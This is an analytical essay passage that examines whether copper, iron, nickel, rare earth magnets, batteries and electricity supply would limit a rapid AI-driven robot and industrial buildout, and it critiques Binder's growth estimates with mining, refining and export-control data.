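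In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes that the mining equipment needed per tonne of metal rises in proportion to the rock mined. One study he cites, covering 34 metals from ore to finished metal, implies that halving the ore grade raises energy use about 1.5-fold, less than the doubling expected under his rule. Another, covering only mining and milling, finds a rise steeper than his rule, because mills have to grind poorer ore more finely. Chile's copper mines fit the steeper estimate. Their grades fell by a quarter between 2003 and 2013, which by Binder's rule should have raised energy use per tonne by a third. Their energy use rose 46 percent, though some of that may reflect higher output or deeper pits.

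### How much copper there is

Reserves are the metal that companies could mine profitably today. Resources also include known or estimated deposits that they cannot yet mine at a profit. *Copper*, Flanagan's (2026) summary for the US Geological Survey (USGS), puts world copper reserves at 980 million tonnes and mine output at 23 million tonnes a year. Identified resources still in the ground came to 1.5 billion tonnes in 2015, and the USGS estimated that undiscovered deposits held another 3.5 billion. Binder's figure of 2.1 billion tonnes for identified resources includes 600 million tonnes that miners had already extracted.

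Binder argues that nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the economy's buildings and equipment would require mining about as much again. He takes the grade of the last and poorest ore from a curve of known deposits. The table also gives the amount of copper required and the amount of rock mined per tonne of copper.

| Size of economy | Extra copper needed | Grade of poorest ore mined | Ore per tonne of copper | Mining equipment per tonne |
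|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | none | 0.50% | 200 tonnes | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.8 billion tonnes | 0.37% | 270 tonnes | 1.35 times |
| 5 times | 3.2 billion tonnes | 0.25% | 400 tonnes | 2 times |
| 10 times | 7.2 billion tonnes | 0.15% | 670 tonnes | 3.3 times |

Today's copper reserves are enough for the first doubling. A fivefold economy would need more than twice the identified resources, so prospectors would first have to find much of the copper. A tenfold economy would need more than the USGS estimates exists in identified and undiscovered deposits combined. Binder puts total extraction for a tenfold economy at only "more than 5,000" million tonnes, but ten times 800 million is 8,000 million. If part of the 800 million tonnes is in landfills, the stock in use is smaller and so are all these requirements, but a tenfold economy would probably still need more than the USGS total.

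Arndt and Philibert (2025) point out that estimates of copper reserves and resources have also grown constantly, and argue that miners have learned to work poorer deposits without major increases in energy use. They expect only a small fall in ore grade. But they consider demand that grows about as fast as in recent decades, and an economy ten times as large as today's would need nine times as much copper as people have ever mined.

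Mining poorer and poorer ore eventually reaches a chemical limit called the mineralogical barrier, which the geologist Brian Skinner proposed in 1976. In ore above a grade of about 0.1 percent, copper forms its own mineral grains, which a mill can separate from the rest of the rock. Below that grade, the copper atoms are scattered inside the crystals of ordinary minerals, and extracting them requires breaking down the whole rock chemically, which takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Skinner also argued that little copper exists at grades between these two kinds of rock. Binder accepts that his smooth curve probably stops holding when the economy is about ten times its present size. The 0.15 percent ore in the last row is below the 0.2 percent that he gives as the lowest practical grade for conventional mills.

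### What poorer ore does to the growth rate

Up to that barrier, poorer ore hardly slows growth. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines need twice as much equipment per tonne, Binder's growth rate falls only from 0.788 a year to 0.786. It falls to 0.780 if they need five times as much, and to 0.770 if they need ten times as much. The tenfold increase adds about a week to a doubling time of ten and a half months.

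Mining beyond the barrier could slow growth much more. Binder's figures stop at 20 times the equipment, but if their pattern continued, needing 100 times the equipment would cut the growth rate to about 0.63, and needing 1,000 times would cut it to about 0.22, or a doubling every three years. This is only a rough guide, because Binder varies only the equipment, while the barrier mainly raises energy use. Manufacturers would in any case stop using copper for most purposes long before it became that expensive.

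### Aluminum, iron and nickel

Aluminum is the main substitute. It makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust, so geology sets no practical limit on it. *Bauxite and Alumina* (Merrill, USGS, 2026) lists reserves of 29 billion tonnes of bauxite, the ore that refiners use now, against output of 440 million tonnes a year. Merrill describes other sources, such as clay, as "essentially inexhaustible", though companies cannot yet use them at a profit. Four tonnes of bauxite yield two tonnes of alumina (aluminum oxide), which yield one tonne of aluminum. Smelting the alumina takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne of aluminum, so the limit on aluminum production is the supply of electricity.

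An aluminum wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Power companies already use aluminum for most overhead lines. Binder notes that motors wound with aluminum are bulkier. The extra size matters little in a pump but a good deal in a robot's wrist. The USGS also lists optical fiber and plastic pipe as substitutes for copper.

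Idle smelters could supply some of this aluminum quickly. *Aluminum* (Merrill, 2026) puts world production at 74 million tonnes in 2025 and capacity at nearly 80 million. Aluminum wiring weighs half as much as the copper wiring it replaces, so the difference of nearly 6 million tonnes could replace 11 or 12 million tonnes of copper wiring a year, about half of what copper mines produce. Chinese smelters already run at full capacity, so the idle plants are elsewhere, many of them presumably because their power costs too much. Restarting them need not take long. A company in South Carolina announced in August 2025 that it would bring back more than 50,000 tonnes of yearly capacity and planned to reach full production by the middle of 2026.

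Iron is less of a worry than copper. The richest ores that companies mine hold only about twice as much iron as the poorest, so Binder estimates that even an economy ten times today's size would need at most 1.4 times the equipment per tonne. He estimates that iron reserves would last 76 years at present output, but he divides the tonnage of crude ore by the smaller tonnage left after processing. *Iron Ore* (Tuck, 2026) reports reserves containing 87 billion tonnes of iron and output of 1.6 billion tonnes a year, enough for 54 years. If iron output instead doubled every year, those reserves would last a little over five years, and the 260 billion tonnes in known resources would last just under seven. Binder's claim that iron is unconstrained at any plausible scale holds for a tenfold economy but would fail for a thousandfold one.

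Nickel, which goes mostly into stainless and alloy steels, has the worst spread of ore grades. The richest tenth of deposits holds only 1.7 percent of the metal, compared with 15 to 20 percent for iron. Binder expects nickel mines to need 2.5 times as much equipment per tonne if the economy grows fivefold, and four times as much if it grows tenfold. Steelmakers can reduce their need for nickel by making low-nickel steels. The seabed might supply more nickel. Stewart (2026), in *Nickel*, cites an estimate of 4.5 billion tonnes there, over ten times the resources on land. Nobody had mined it commercially by 2025, and the international authority in charge had not finished its rules.

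### How long a mine takes to open

*From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026), the latest study of mine lead times, covers 232 projects and was written for the data company S&P Global. The 203 mines already operating took an average of 14 years to go from discovery to production. The other 29 have finished their feasibility studies but not opened, and will have taken an average of nearly 30 years if they open on schedule. The average for all 232 is 16 years.

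The operating mines were all discovered and opened between 1990 and 2025, so the sample leaves out any that took more than 35 years, and 14 years is probably too low for mines in general. The unopened group has the opposite bias, because projects that went smoothly would already have opened. A similar difference in which projects are counted probably explains two conflicting figures for the United States. S&P Global (2024) put the American average at almost 29 years, counting projects that have yet to open, while S&P Global (2025) put it at 19.1 years, against 15.5 worldwide.

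Mines are taking longer to open. Those that started up between 2020 and 2023 took 17.9 years on average, compared with 12.7 years for those that opened 15 years earlier (Manalo, 2024). The Oregon Group's *Average lead time almost 18 years for mines started in 2020–23* attributes the increase to longer exploration, studies and permitting, and to a longer wait for money and construction permits after the studies are finished. These stages all come before construction, but public figures rarely show how many years each one takes. The critic who argued with Davidson about mines said that most of the time passes before construction. If so, robot builders could shorten only a small part of the total.

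S&P Global examined 127 mines that opened between 2002 and 2023 and found that lead times varied widely around the average, from six years to 32. Even the fastest mine took longer than the four years Binder allows for the first doubling of electricity.

High copper prices have not led companies to plan enough mines to meet expected demand. S&P Global (2025) reports that the Kamoa-Kakula copper mine in the Democratic Republic of the Congo cost $10,177 per tonne of yearly capacity to build, which is cheap compared with the projects now planned, and spent about $5,000 to produce each tonne. At the mid-2026 copper price of about $13,500 a tonne, a mine with those costs would repay its investment in about 14 months of full production, before taxes and interest. Even so, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects planned projects to leave copper supply about 25 percent short of demand in 2035,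 on forecasts that include no robot buildout.

Companies can expand an existing mine much faster than they can open a new one. The IEA's projected copper shortfall for 2035 has shrunk from the 30 percent projected a year earlier, and *Copper supply gap* (2026), an opinion article, attributes nearly all of the improvement to expansions and longer lives for existing mines. *Critical Minerals, Strategic Materials and Mineral Policy*, from the Peruvian institute of mining engineers (IIMP), estimates that better processing, recovering copper from waste and using lower-grade ore could raise output at existing copper mines by 10 percent. It puts this at 2.5 to 3 million tonnes a year, though a tenth of present output is closer to 2.3 million. But according to *Acid test* (2026), a trade article on the IEA's latest outlook, the investment needed per tonne of capacity added by expansion has risen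 65 percent since 2020 and now approaches the figure for a new mine.

### From ore to metal

Most copper concentrate goes to a smelter, which melts it and drives off most of the sulfur and iron. A refinery then dissolves the impure copper and uses an electric current to deposit it as nearly pure sheets. Some mines skip the smelter by trickling acid through the ore and recovering the copper from the liquid. More than 15 percent of new copper comes from this process, which needs a steady supply of sulfuric acid. The acid became scarce in 2026, when the Strait of Hormuz closed to much of the sulfur trade and China banned acid exports. *Acid test* reports that some producers had only 30 to 60 days of sulfur or acid in stock.

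Iron is simpler to process. A blast furnace removes oxygen from the ore using coke made from coal, and a second furnace turns the iron into steel. Nickel has two main processing routes, depending on the ore. The OECD describes one in which a kiln and an electric furnace make an iron-nickel alloy for stainless steel, and another in which hot acid under pressure dissolves the ore to make nickel for batteries.

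Many countries mine these metals, but China refines a large share of them. It mines 8 percent of the world's copper, but its refineries produced 14 million of the world's 29 million tonnes of refined copper in 2025. It also makes about 60 percent of the world's alumina and aluminum. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) attributes this kind of concentration to operating experience, large plants, and clusters of suppliers and customers. Refining projects elsewhere cost 20 percent to over 150 percent more to build and about 50 percent more to run. Much of this extra cost comes from the industry already being concentrated in China, so it could shrink if another country built at the same scale, but the first plants there would still have to pay it.

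China shows how fast refining can expand. Its share of world copper smelting capacity rose from about 15 percent in 2005 to 50 percent in 2025, according to the IEA, and it accounted for over 90 percent of the growth. Its output of refined copper rose by 1.6 million tonnes, or 13 percent, in 2025, according to Flanagan. Smelting capacity has outgrown the supply of concentrate from mines. Mining companies normally pay a fee to have their concentrate smelted, but smelters were competing so hard for it that the benchmark fee for 2026 was zero. Smelters outside China were running at below 70 percent of capacity, compared with about 85 percent in China. Running them all at the Chinese rate would raise world output by roughly a tenth, if there were enough concentrate. For now, if demand for copper rose suddenly, mining would limit supply before smelting did.

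Indonesian nickel is the best recent case of a country expanding mines and smelters together. Indonesia produced 54 percent of the world's nickel ore in 2023 (Chung, *The Mineral Industry of Indonesia*) and about two-thirds of mined nickel in 2025. Mining Technology's *Capacity additions to lift Indonesia’s nickel supply in 2026* (2026) attributes this mainly to investment led by China. Stewart estimates that Indonesian mine output rose 13 percent in 2025, a rate that would double it in a little under six years. Prices were falling and nickel was in surplus, so miners could probably have expanded faster. The government also limited output through quotas. In July 2025, it raised the Weda Bay mine's yearly quota from 32 to 42 million tonnes of wet ore, and Mining Technology expected production to rise that same year.

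World output of a major metal has never grown nearly as fast as the fast forecasts project. World steel output took 13 years to nearly double during China's construction boom, rising from 850 million tonnes in 2000 to 1,654 million in 2013, according to worldsteel's *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026). It had grown about as fast in the 1950s. Demand set the pace in both periods, and steelmakers might have gone faster if customers had wanted more. Even so, both periods fall far short of Binder's calculation of the transition to fast growth, in which American metal output doubles within months.

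### Where the growth models leave out time

The delay in Binder's calculation starts when builders commit steel and machines, so it leaves out the earlier years of exploration, studies and permits. This omission is partly fair for steady growth, since prospecting ties up little equipment, but prospecting still has to happen early enough. If metal output doubled every year and every mine took 14 years to open after discovery, prospectors would have to find about 16,000 times as much metal today as the mines now opening will produce.

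Davidson's idea of starting many mines at once works better for the first doubling of copper in use than his critic allowed, because the deposits are already known. But builders would lack the time and permission to open them. Doubling the copper in use over four years would take about 200 million tonnes a year, nearly nine times what mines now produce. A buildout with few new homes would need less, since buildings account for 42 percent of American copper use and industrial machinery for only 7 percent. Even half that amount would require mine output to more than quadruple, while expansions of existing mines are expected to add only about a tenth. Recycling would not fill the gap, because reusing all worn-out copper would only keep the total in use from shrinking.

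Aluminum would help more than anything else in those first years. Aluminum from idle smelters could replace several times as much copper as the mine expansions would add. Known bauxite deposits are so large that further growth would depend mainly on power and on how fast mines, refineries and smelters could be built. The buildout would then use copper mostly where no other material would work.

### Which stages AI could shorten

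Exploration could gain the most from AI. Panorama Minero's *AI and Mining* reports that the best predictive models can cut the area prospectors have to search by up to 80 percent. Its main example is Mingomba, a Zambian copper deposit that KoBold took from discovery to development in five years, compared with a world average of nearly 18. This comparison overstates KoBold's speed, because the average measures time to production, which Mingomba has not reached. Better exploration would be especially useful now, because recent copper discoveries appear scarce. According to *Acid test*, only 5 percent of the copper deposits found in the past 35 years date from the last ten, although some recent finds may not have been recognized yet. Drilling is still needed to confirm the models' predictions. Robots could drill many holes at once, which would save more time than faster analysis alone.

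AI could also do most of the engineering studies quickly, and a reliable study might make it easier to raise money. Vespignani and Smyth (2024) argue that investors demand a higher return when a project's technical and political problems may surface after they have spent heavily. That discourages investment and could reduce AI's contribution to mining productivity. They also think AI could lower the return investors demand by making projects shorter and less risky. AI would do less to reduce political risk. In October 2025, for example, Ecuador's government revoked the license of the Loma Larga gold project, four months after issuing it, because of local protests over water.

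Manalo names permits as the main cause of delay for mines due to open from 2026 onward. Permits depend on governments and the people who live near the deposits. The Resolution copper project in Arizona may open in the mid-2030s, about 40 years after the deposit was discovered. Much of that time has gone into disputes over land that Native American tribes hold sacred.

More machines would speed up some kinds of digging more than others. Crews can dig an open pit from many sides at once, so extra machines and night work would help, and the buildout would supply the machines. A deep mine is harder to speed up because crews can only lengthen a shaft from its end. Resolution's ore lies a kilometer down, and Manalo expects construction to take longer than at a typical mine. Accidents also limit output. A mudflow at the Grasberg mine in Indonesia halved its output in 2025, and full recovery may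 not come until 2028. Robots could enter a damaged tunnel before it was safe for people, but they would still have to clear it.

In refining, AI could copy operating knowledge from one plant to the next, which would reduce China's advantage. The IEA notes that new plants outside the leading countries often spend a long time adjusting their processes before their products pass inspection, and that very few companies make some of the equipment. Copied settings would help with the adjustment, but plants would still need equipment such as furnaces, and leaching plants would still need acid.

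The most telling evidence would be how quickly robot crews could bring already explored and licensed deposits to full production. If it took two years, metal would probably not limit a doubling of electricity in four years, provided governments had licensed enough deposits. If it still took five or six, the buildout would have to rely on existing mines, expansions and aluminum until the new mines opened. For exploration, evidence will come when KoBold's Mingomba project ships copper, but comparing discoveries per kilometer drilled with and without AI would provide it sooner.

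## Rare earth magnets and batteries

A humanoid robot needs about 4 kilograms of rare earth magnets and a battery far smaller than a car's. The world already makes enough magnets and batteries for tens of millions of humanoids a year, if other buyers gave up their share. But China makes nearly all of the magnets and refines most of the battery materials, so a country that lost access to Chinese supply could build far fewer robots until it had its own refineries and magnet plants.

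### Why robot motors use neodymium magnets

An electric motor turns because the magnetic field around its coils pushes against a second magnetic field. In many motors, permanent magnets supply the second field, and stronger magnets give more turning force for the same size and weight. Weight matters a great deal in a robot's arm because the shoulder motor has to lift the motors in the elbow and wrist.

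Robot makers therefore use neodymium-iron-boron magnets, which are among the strongest available. They are mostly iron, with about 30 percent by weight made up of rare earths, a family of 17 chemically similar metals. The main rare earths in these magnets are neodymium and praseodymium. A magnet that gets too hot can permanently lose some of its strength. This is a risk in robots because holding up a heavy load keeps current flowing through the motors, which heats them even while the robot stands still. To prevent the loss, magnet makers add small amounts of two scarcer rare earths, dysprosium and terbium. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, dysprosium makes up 2 to 4 percent of a magnet designed for high temperatures.

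### From ore to magnet

Mining companies crush and concentrate rare earth ore, and chemical plants dissolve the concentrate and separate the elements. Separation is the hardest step because the rare earths react in almost the same way. Plants usually mix the solution with an organic liquid that absorbs some elements slightly more readily than others, and repeat this many times to produce pure oxides. An electric current then turns the oxides into metal. Magnet makers melt the metal with iron and boron, grind the alloy into powder and press it in a magnetic field so that the grains line up. They heat the pressed blocks until the grains fuse, then cut, coat and magnetize them.

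China dominates the later steps more than the earlier ones, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. The last column gives the yearly capacity that existing and announced projects outside China would have by 2035, counting only the weight of the rare earths.

| Step | China's share in 2024 | Capacity elsewhere by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Mining of magnet rare earths | 60% | over 50,000 tonnes |
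| Refining | 91% | under 40,000 tonnes |
| Permanent magnets | 94% | about 18,000 tonnes |

China made only about half of the world's rare earth magnets in 2005. Its refineries now process more ore than its mines produce, so it also depends on foreign suppliers. In the first nine months of 2026, China imported about 77,000 tonnes of rare earths and exported about 44,000, according to SMM's *China's Rare Earth Exports Up 6.7% in Sept, Imports Down Slightly Year-on-Year* (2026).

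New projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia modestly reduced China's share of refining in 2025, according to the IEA. *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, describes the capacity outside China as relatively small. Magnet making outside China is further behind. The planned 18,000 tonnes of rare earths would be enough for about 60,000 tonnes of magnets, or 15 million humanoids a year, but electric cars and wind turbines would need most of those magnets. Even with their planned expansions, the magnet plants now operating outside China would meet less than a fifth of demand outside China in 2035. Many of the other projects have not secured funding, so the 2035 figures are better read as what companies hope to build than as a forecast.

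### Dysprosium and the balance problem

The world's rare earth reserves exceed 90 million tonnes, over 200 times the amount mined in 2024, so there is no general shortage. But the elements occur together in proportions that miners cannot choose. Mining dysprosium also produces much larger amounts of cerium and lanthanum, which sell for little. This mismatch between what the ore contains and what buyers want is called the balance problem.

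Binder estimates that supplying dysprosium to a much larger magnet industry would require mining and processing 50 to 100 kilograms of rare earths for each kilogram of dysprosium. A robot with 4 kilograms of high-temperature magnets contains 80 to 160 grams of dysprosium, so refiners would have to process 4 to 16 kilograms of rare earths per robot. The ratio depends on the deposit. Most dysprosium comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar, and many hard-rock ores elsewhere contain much less of it.

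Mining companies now hesitate to produce more dysprosium because they cannot sell everything they extract with it. Binder expects a post-AGI economy to mine what it needs and store or discard the rest. The cost should not prevent this. Rare earths account for about 40 percent of the cost of a magnet but less than 1 percent of a car's value, and the IEA calculates that tripling their price would make a car only 0.1 percent more expensive. Robot makers could therefore pay a dysprosium price high enough to cover the cost of the whole mine. Miners would still have to deal with the waste. They usually extract rare earths from clay by pumping chemicals into the ground, which leaves acidic liquid and radioactive residues, and producing more dysprosium this way would leave more of both.

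### Substitutes that exist and substitutes that don't yet

Ferrite magnets, made mainly from iron oxide, are cheap and already mass-produced, but they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy as neodymium magnets of the same size. Ferrite's lower density reduces the weight penalty, but storing the same energy as 4 kilograms of neodymium magnets would still take roughly 26 kilograms of ferrite, about a third of the weight of the 80-kilogram humanoid that Todd has in mind. A designer could instead use weaker motors and gear them down further, but the robot would move more slowly.

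Induction motors and electrically excited motors need no permanent magnets because they create both magnetic fields with electric currents. Factories can already make these motors in large numbers, and they suit pumps, conveyors and vehicles, where a heavier motor matters little. The market research firm Adamas Intelligence warns that switching to them would increase demand for other critical materials. Still, much of the robot buildout would consist of machines without arms or legs, so manufacturers could save the strongest magnets for the joints that need them.

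Magnet makers can also use less dysprosium. A hot magnet tends to lose its magnetization first at the surfaces of its crystal grains. In grain boundary diffusion, makers coat the finished magnet with dysprosium or terbium and heat it so that the metal seeps in along those surfaces. This uses much less of the metal than mixing it through the whole alloy. Makers already use the process, but the IEA reports that patents cover much of it and that the only equipment supplier outside China reportedly charges over ten times as much as Chinese suppliers.

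Iron-nitrogen magnets would need no rare earths. Adamas lists them as a possible alternative, but they need more development before robot makers could rely on them in hot, heavily loaded joints.

After China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, the Japanese government worked with industry to reduce demand for rare earths through substitution and more economical use. Japan's demand is now 30 percent lower than in 2010, according to the IEA. A similar saving would help a country through a shortage, but if an industry doubled in size every year, its growth would offset the saving in about six months.

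### Magnets for 100 million humanoids

Argus Media reports industry estimates of 3.5 to 4 kilograms of rare earth magnets per humanoid robot. In *Humanoid robotics sector accelerates on multiple commercialization fronts in March*, Adamas Intelligence expects about 4 kilograms in an advanced model. At those rates, a hundred million humanoids would need 350,000 to 400,000 tonnes of magnets.

Adamas Intelligence calculates that ten billion humanoids would take 186 times the world's yearly output of neodymium magnets. At that rate, one year's output would be enough for about 54 million humanoids, and 100 million would take just under two years' output. The world's supply of planetary reducers, a type of gearbox, would be enough for only half a million robots a year, so gearboxes would limit humanoid production long before magnets did.

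Dysprosium supply is a tighter limit. 100 million humanoids would need 8,000 to 16,000 tonnes of it if all their magnets were high-temperature ones. By Binder's ratio, refiners would have to process 400,000 to 1.6 million tonnes of rare earths to get that much, or one to four years of world output. Grain boundary diffusion and using ordinary magnets in joints that stay cool would both reduce the amount needed.

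Alden, in *The robot boom has a magnet problem*, writes that many forecasts of humanoid robot production list magnets and refining as a possible bottleneck. How serious the bottleneck would be depends on the forecast. The most cautious he mentions, from Goldman Sachs, is 700,000 robots a year by 2035, which would take little more than 1 percent of today's magnet output. The highest is Elon Musk's prediction of ten billion robots by 2040, which would require an enormous expansion of magnet production.

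### China's export controls

In April 2025, China responded to American tariffs by requiring licenses to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and magnets containing them. Exports fell sharply for two months. Some carmakers in the United States and Europe cut production or briefly shut down because they could not get magnets. Exports recovered after China began granting licenses, but magnets made outside China remained more expensive.

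The controls also affected Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. *Musk on rare earth export restrictions* (Adamas Intelligence, 2025) reports that Musk told investors that month that the robot's arm actuators use permanent magnets and that the restrictions had caused problems. *Elon Musk says Tesla will have ‘thousands’ of Optimus robots* (McKenna, 2025) reports that he still hoped to have thousands by the end of the year. Even 5,000 robots would need only about 20 tonnes of magnets, and China has since exported 300 times as much in a single month, so Tesla was limited by permission to import magnets rather than by the capacity to make them.

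China went much further in October 2025. Pillsbury's *China suspends export controls* (2025) describes new controls on five more rare earths and on the equipment and technical knowledge for processing them. China also announced that foreign companies would need licenses to trade products containing even traces of certain Chinese rare earths. Other measures covered battery materials and battery-making machines. The IEA estimates that the rare earth controls, if fully enforced, would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk.

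China suspended the October measures in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with the United States. The suspension was due to last until November 10, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025). A day before it was due to end, China extended it to January 10, 2027, as The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. The April 2025 rules were never suspended, and Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that exporters still need licenses for dysprosium and terbium. In December 2025, China made those licenses easier to get for some buyers by giving at least three magnet makers general licenses to supply particular customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China issues first batch of ‘general’ rare-earth export licences to magnet makers*.

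Chinese magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, but Hsiao (2026), in *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, argues that political decisions increasingly determine who receives them. In September China exported 6,165 tonnes, including 2,454 to the European Union, 604 to the United States and 172 to Japan, according to 최, in *중 희토류 영구자석 수출 EU·미국 늘리고 일본은 19% 감축*. Japan has been in a diplomatic dispute with China, which tightened controls on exports to Japan in January. China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026) reports that magnet shipments to Japan were 52 percent lower in July than a year earlier, and 17 percent lower in August.

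China also has reasons for restraint. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says that reimposing the rare earth controls would wreck the truce. This risk might deter China less if it believed a rival was about to gain a decisive lead in robots.

### Batteries

A lithium-ion battery stores energy by moving lithium ions between two electrodes, the anode and the cathode. The anode is usually graphite, and the cathode may contain either nickel and cobalt or iron and phosphate.

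If each humanoid carried a 3-kilowatt-hour battery, it could run for about three hours at the 1 kilowatt that Binder assumes a robot draws. A hundred million robots would need 300 million kilowatt-hours of batteries, or 15 percent of the 2 billion that Epoch AI says the world makes each year. If each robot had a spare battery, so it could work while the other charged, the share would be 30 percent. Todd's billion humanoids a year would need one and a half times today's output even without spares. Electric cars and grid storage compete for the same batteries, but humanoids alone would not strain supply until makers were producing hundreds of millions a year.

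Lithium is plentiful. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts reserves at 30 million tonnes and yearly output at 240,000 tonnes, a rate at which reserves would last 125 years. It says supplies would last 48 years at ten times today's output, but that figure counts all 115 million tonnes of known resources. Reserves alone would last 12 or 13 years. If output doubled every year, reserves would last about six and a half years and resources a little over eight.

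Lithium could run short much sooner because companies are not opening enough mines and refineries. The IEA expects demand to exceed supply through 2035. Lithium companies cut investment by around 40 percent in 2025 after a fall in prices, even though prices more than doubled between January 2025 and April 2026. Latin America produces about a quarter of the world's lithium and has built its own processing plants. The IEA expects the region's output to grow by nearly half by the end of the decade. But China is the largest refiner, and a country with its own mines still needs access to refineries to get battery-grade lithium.

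Cobalt is easier to avoid, because batteries with lithium iron phosphate cathodes contain neither cobalt nor nickel, and manufacturers already produce them in very large numbers. These batteries are heavier for the energy they store, so a robot would carry a slightly heavier battery or recharge more often. Miners cannot easily raise output of cobalt alone, because they produce almost all of it as a byproduct of copper and nickel. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has also limited its exports, which was the main reason cobalt prices rose by about 130 percent.

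These batteries still need graphite, and China supplied nearly all of the recent growth in refined graphite. The IEA estimates that a halt to trade in battery-grade graphite would threaten over $300 billion a year of production outside China. Only a handful of companies outside China sell the main processing equipment. In late November 2026, China extended its pause on stricter reviews of graphite exports to the United States until January 27, 2027, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China's general license rules and its ban on sales for military purposes remain. Other countries could make graphite from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, so they would be short of furnaces and know-how rather than ore.

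Sodium-ion batteries replace lithium with sodium, which is abundant in salt, and usually replace graphite with another form of carbon. Many also avoid nickel and cobalt. Manufacturers already sell them, but in much smaller numbers than lithium batteries. They generally store less energy per kilogram, so they suit factory vehicles and stationary machines better than humanoids. If those vehicles and machines switched to sodium, more lithium and graphite would be left for robots.

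### Open trade and a country cut off from China

With open trade, magnets and batteries would probably not slow the first few doublings of robot production. On Binder's path, about 20 million robots would be in use in the fourth year after full automation. If all were humanoids, they would need less than five months of today's magnet output, and that demand would be spread over several years. If 300 million were in use by the eighth year and half of those were built that year, robot makers would need nearly three times today's yearly magnet output. Magnet makers would have to expand a great deal, but much less than makers of planetary reducers, who would need to produce about 300 times as many as now. Dysprosium could still limit particular designs, because new mines take a long time to open.

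A country cut off from Chinese supply would be in a much worse position. The plants outside China that make 6 percent of the world's magnets could supply about three million humanoids a year if nobody else used their output. A single country would have to share that output with foreign carmakers and armed forces, and many of these plants may need Chinese metal. Tesla alone plans to make a million Optimus robots a year, according to Argus Media, though Tesla has given no date. At 4 kilograms of magnets each, those robots would use more than half of what the United States would import from China in a year at September's rate. The October 2025 rules, if enforced, could also stop the country from buying products made elsewhere that contain Chinese magnets.

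The cheapest protection is a stockpile. The IEA estimates that storing a year's worth of exposed rare earth and magnet imports for all countries outside China would have a net operating cost of around $200 million. A year may not be long enough to build replacement capacity, because some of the equipment for separating rare earths and making magnets takes several years to arrive. Companies outside China also lack data on how best to separate the elements and experience making magnets to strict specifications. AI could run many experiments at once to fill these gaps, and robots could build the furnaces and presses. The IEA estimates that meeting demand outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years, which is small for an economy about to automate all its work.

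For a cut-off country, the shortage looks more like a delay of several years than a permanent limit. But an early delay could matter a great deal. If robot output doubled every year, a three-year lead would keep China's output eight times as high. The cut-off country could shorten the wait by building wheeled machines with magnet-free motors and saving its stockpiled magnets for robots that need light, strong arms.

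Two demonstrations would show how long a country might have to wait if it lost access to Chinese magnets. One is a plant that makes high-temperature magnets from ore without Chinese materials or equipment, and reaches full output within two years of the first equipment order. The other is a humanoid robot without rare earth magnets that lifts the same loads as a standard model for a full shift without overheating. If both succeeded, the loss would delay the country by a couple of years at most. If neither did, the country would depend on its stockpile and whatever its allies could spare.

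## Power plants, grids and land for energy

Smelters, magnet furnaces and robots all run on electricity. Binder calculates that in the first years after full automation, electricity would take longer to double than any other major industry. An economy could keep burning fossil fuels for a while, but oil would run short within about two doublings, and cleaner sources need so much equipment that growth would slow. Much lighter solar panels could remove this limit, but so far they are only a design. Today, American builders wait years for turbines and grid connections.

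### Why electricity is slow to double

Doubling a country's electricity supply means building as many power plants and lines as it has accumulated over decades. Those plants are also expensive. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives today's power supply a capital intensity of 7.6, compared with about 3 for the whole economy.

Longer operating hours would raise output less at power plants than in other industries. A factory that goes from one shift to three can make far more with the same machines, but power plants already operate for the equivalent of about 140 of the 168 hours in a week, compared with 46 for mines and 40 for construction crews. Utilities use only about 73 percent of their capacity on average, but they keep much of the rest for hours of peak demand.

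A power shortage would also spread quickly. A factory can stockpile months' worth of steel, but storing even a night's electricity takes a large battery. Power plants need steel, copper and aluminum, whose producers are among the heaviest users of power.

### Growth rates with each energy source

Binder recalculates the maximum growth rate for scenarios in which a single energy source powers the whole American grid. In the solar, wind and nuclear scenarios, the rest of the economy also gives up fossil fuels, which raises demand for electricity by 42 percent. The rates below assume that factories run round the clock and reinvest everything, with no construction delays. The solar, wind and nuclear figures use projected 2030 costs.

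| Energy source | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Solar without batteries | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Wind | 0.65 | 13 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas five times as costly to extract | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |

Adding batteries cuts solar's growth rate by a third. At 2023 costs, the growth rate with batteries is only 0.37, and Binder expects it to reach 0.49 by 2035. Even these figures may be too high, because Binder counts only four hours of storage, which would not keep a factory running until morning. Factories would need more batteries or another source of power for the rest of the night. A real grid would mix several sources, which should reduce the problem.

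Binder also assumes that one unit of electricity can do the work of three units of fuel. This assumption is reasonable for vehicles, because an electric motor wastes much less energy than an engine. A cement kiln uses the energy as heat, so switching to electricity saves far less. If heavy industry made up a larger share of a fast-growing economy, as Binder expects, demand for electricity would rise by more than 42 percent.

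Nuclear power's small lead over solar with batteries would probably disappear if construction delays were included. Reactors take years to finish, while a solar farm can start producing power as soon as its first rows of panels are connected.

Fossil fuels give faster growth than nuclear power or solar with batteries, even if oil and gas cost five times as much to extract. A government racing a rival would therefore have a reason to keep burning them. Binder expects a switch away from fossil fuels because oil is finite and because burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate, but only the limited supply of oil would physically force anyone to stop.

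### How far oil, gas and coal would stretch

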